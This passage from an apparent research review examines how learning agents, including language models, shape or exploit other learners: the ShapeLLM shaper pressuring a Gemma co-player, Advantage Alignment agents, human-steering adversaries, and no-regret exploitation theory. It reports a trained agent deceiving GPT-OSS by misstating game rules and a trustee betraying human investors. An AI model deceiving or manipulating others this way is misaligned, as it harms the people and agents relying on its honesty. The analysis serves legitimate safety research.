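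The researchers' method, ShapeLLM, puts this information in the prompt. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each joint outcome, which carries over between episodes. The naive co-player's prompt contains only the rules and the last round's moves. Both players are copies of Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters, and answer with a single token. The co-player updates after each 20-round episode, while the shaper updates on its total reward after five episodes. Like M-FOS, ShapeLLM uses no derivative of the co-player's learning.

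After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average points per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

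The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Even the harshest extortion strategy would earn less than 3.67 against a full cooperator and leave the co-player at least 1. The shaper went well beyond these limits. It first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The co-player ended up cooperating with a near-constant defector, although it would have gained about 0.9 points a round by defecting. It may have kept cooperating because a learner that hardly ever defects gets little evidence that defection earns more, but the researchers did not test this.

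Shaping succeeded whether the co-player initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the shaper earned at least 3.95 in each case. In a control experiment, Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes, and the pair still ended in mutual defection. But the count restarted with each episode, so this learner lacked both the shaper's longer memory and its longer return. The control therefore does not show whether measure (b) or measure (c), withholding information, would have been enough to prevent the shaping.

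The last two rows of the table show shaping that helps the co-player. In a stag hunt, two players get 4 points each if both hunt stag. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so hunting hare is safer. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while pairs with a shaper learned to hunt stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the co-player's score rose from 1.00 to 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with both players' total did not work, because the shaper then gets 4 for cooperating with a defector and 2 for defecting, so it cooperates while its co-player exploits it.

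These experiments used a single small model and games with two moves, without conversation. The researchers also tuned the shaper's training settings for each game while keeping most of the naive learners' settings fixed. The shaper may therefore have influenced its co-players more than it would have if developers had tuned both systems equally well.

### Exploiters and reciprocal agents

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues wanted language models that cooperate but are not easy to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, they compared Advantage Alignment with two simpler training methods, in which agents maximised either their own reward or the sum of both players' rewards.

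| First agent and second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained on their own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward and own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward did best among themselves but lost badly to selfish ones. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against selfish agents. They punished greedy proposals and cooperated again once the other player did. They also took advantage of players who never retaliated. In a related bargaining game without messages, they averaged 134 points against unconditional cooperators, which averaged 103.

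The researchers then trained a new agent to exploit a fixed opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to pull ahead, sometimes by misstating the rules, and GPT-OSS accepted these false claims. For example, when the agent held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, the agent said that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS should therefore ask for fewer coins.

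The agent that learned to deceive GPT-OSS was a naive learner, and GPT-OSS never updated its weights, so measure (b) was fully in place. To prevent this kind of manipulation, a developer would need something other than naive-learner training, such as a penalty for false statements.

When the opponent was a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the same kind of training led the new agent to cooperate, because cooperation was its best response. A system can therefore shape other learners after it has stopped learning, by following a reciprocal policy.

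Training such an agent was unreliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, failed because the model began producing malformed output. Competing companies may also be unwilling to share the rewards that Advantage Alignment needs during training.

### Steering people towards profit or fairness

Experiments on people show that an adversary can learn to steer a learner without practising on that learner. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small recurrent network to predict people's choices in a task. They then froze this model of a human learner, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it, and tested the adversary on new participants.

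In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice had earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while making participants prefer one of them. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time. The adversary placed both squares' rewards on trials when participants were likely to choose the target, so they tended to receive the target's rewards and miss the other square's.

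The adversary was much more effective when it had an accurate model of the learner. An adversary trained on Q-learners got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73% of the time, while the one trained on human data managed only 55%. This suggests that withholding data about how people learn could make them harder to steer. Withholding one person's responses may not be enough, though. In the second task, participants had to press a key for a common symbol and not press it for a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared without seeing the participant's responses. Participants still made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

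The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send some to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to maximise its own earnings and another to minimise the difference between the two players' total earnings.

The profit-seeking trustee made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than the fair trustee or one that repaid at random. The fair trustee left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two. It also made generous early repayments to encourage small investors to send more, because it could not balance the earnings if they invested too little. When an investor sent 10 units, the fair trustee returned about a third of the tripled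 amount, which left each player with roughly 20.

Both trustees used the same model of human learning and the same training algorithm. Only their rewards differed, so the ability to shape people was separate from the aim it served. A safeguard that removed the reward for influencing people would have prevented both the exploitation and the steering towards fairness. The experimenters could change the aim in this experiment because they could count everyone's money.

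Because a human co-player can learn after every round, measure (b) would mean counting only the current round. A trustee trained to maximise its own earnings in each round separately would never return anything.

These were small online tasks that paid a cent for each reward or unit earned. In the first two, the adversary controlled the environment itself, and it had the ordinary role of another player only in the trust game.

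### When a naive learner can be exploited

Game theorists have proved how much an opponent can gain from certain naive learners. Their results concern no-regret learners, which judge each action by what it would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. Let $r_{i,t}$ be the payoff that action $i$ would have earned in round $t$, and $i_t$ the action the learner took. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

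$$\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_{i,t}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_{i_t,t}.$$

A no-regret algorithm ensures that expected regret per round shrinks towards zero as play continues. Such a learner is naive because the regret calculation leaves out how the opponent would have responded to different play.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare the opponent's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn in a single round by publicly committing to a possibly random strategy and letting the learner choose its best reply. They prove that the opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative, whatever the opponent does). The opponent cannot get more than this value in the long run if the players' payoffs always add up to the same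 amount, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has a stronger guarantee called no swap regret.

These results help explain the scores of Segura and colleagues' shaper. In chicken, a player that commits to going straight gets 3 points, and in the stag hunt, a player that commits to stag gets 4. The shaper scored 2.98 and 3.96, close to what a player could get against any no-regret learner by sticking to one move. In matching pennies, however, a no-regret learner would lose almost nothing per round in the long run, while the shaper's co-player lost 0.99.

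In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a learner earns 1 point less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the opponent does in that round. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds, so no opponent can average much more than 1 point against it. Segura and colleagues' naive learner scored only 0.10, so its training algorithm, PPO, did not protect it in this way.

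The guarantee that prevents exploitation in this game also prevents cooperation. A no-regret learner that judges single moves will defect even against a tit-for-tat player, because it takes the opponent's past moves as given and does not count the retaliation its defection provokes.

With three or more actions, even a no-regret learner can be vulnerable. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the opponent chooses a row and the learner a column. The payoffs below list the opponent's first, with one small payoff set to 0.1 for illustration.

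| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent would like to play Bottom and have the learner choose Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle.

Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, while the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. The many algorithms called mean-based do this approximately. The learner plays Left during the first half, after which the totals are 50 for Left, -500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left falls behind Right within about 50 rounds of the second half, but Middle needs all 500 to catch up with Right. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the opponent collects 2 points in each, averaging 0.9 per round over the whole match.

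The learner has no regret at the end, because its total is 0 and no single column would have earned more. However, it would have gained 450 points by playing Middle in the rounds when it played Right, and this missed gain is its swap regret. A no-swap-regret algorithm does nearly as well as if it had replaced each of its actions with the best alternative for the rounds in which it used that action, so the opponent cannot profit from the delay. The profit-seeking trustee used a similar delay against people, who kept trusting it for a while because it had repaid them earlier.

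Even a no-swap-regret learner may do badly. In chicken, it lets a committed opponent go straight every time. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which an opponent can find its best commitment against a no-swap-regret learner in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions, but needs exponentially many rounds against some mean-based learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) proves that an opponent facing two learners instead of one may be unable to secure its Stackelberg value, although a weaker guarantee remains.

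### Users who misreport to their own agents

People can also use naive learners for manipulation when they choose what the agents optimise. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each enter private information, such as a production cost, into a no-regret agent that plays for them. The agents don't try to reward, punish or steer one another, but a user who understands how they learn can gain by giving their own agent false information.

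In one example, two firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce. If both firms report this cost truthfully to their agents, each agent learns to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If one firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, and the rival's agent learns to produce less. The firm that misreported earns 1/32, or about 0.031, while its honest rival's profit falls by about 44%, to 1/64.

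If both firms misreport strategically, they settle on reported costs of 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each. Buyers gain, because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5. But Kolumbus and Nisan give an example of another game in which two misreporting users both do better than two honest ones. They also prove that in two-action games resembling matching pennies, misreporting by both sides leaves their payoffs unchanged in equilibrium.

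Training every agent naively would therefore not remove the incentive to shape other learners. The incentive could pass to the users, who would compare long-run results under different settings, much as an outer training loop does. Auditing the agents' learning rules would not reveal this, so the developer would also have to check who sets the agents' objectives and whether those people can profit from setting them falsely.

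### Adopting the safeguard alone

A developer who adopts the safeguard while others do not may therefore be at a considerable disadvantage, as Segura and colleagues' naive learner was against the shaper.

A supporter of the safeguard can reply that it is meant to protect others from the developer's own system, which is a separate matter from whether that system is itself vulnerable. If a company stops training its assistant to influence how users learn, its users are protected from that influence even if rival companies continue. A developer may reasonably accept lower scores for this, just as a firm may accept lower profits to avoid deceiving its customers.

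The reply is persuasive when the developer bears the loss, but many agents act for someone else. If a shopping agent learns to accept bad terms from a seller's system, the safeguard protects the people the agent might have manipulated but leaves the agent's own user worse off. It can also deprive co-players of help, as in the stag hunt, and it did not stop a naive learner from deceiving GPT-OSS.

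Developers could reduce the exposure without rewarding their agents for shaping others. A no-swap-regret algorithm limits what an opponent can gain, but the proofs cover games with a short list of actions, not the fine-tuning of a language model. Developers could also stop updating the system after deployment and give it a reciprocal policy. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tried to obtain such a policy by prompting alone. Their models played much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to cooperate robustly in the two bargaining games.
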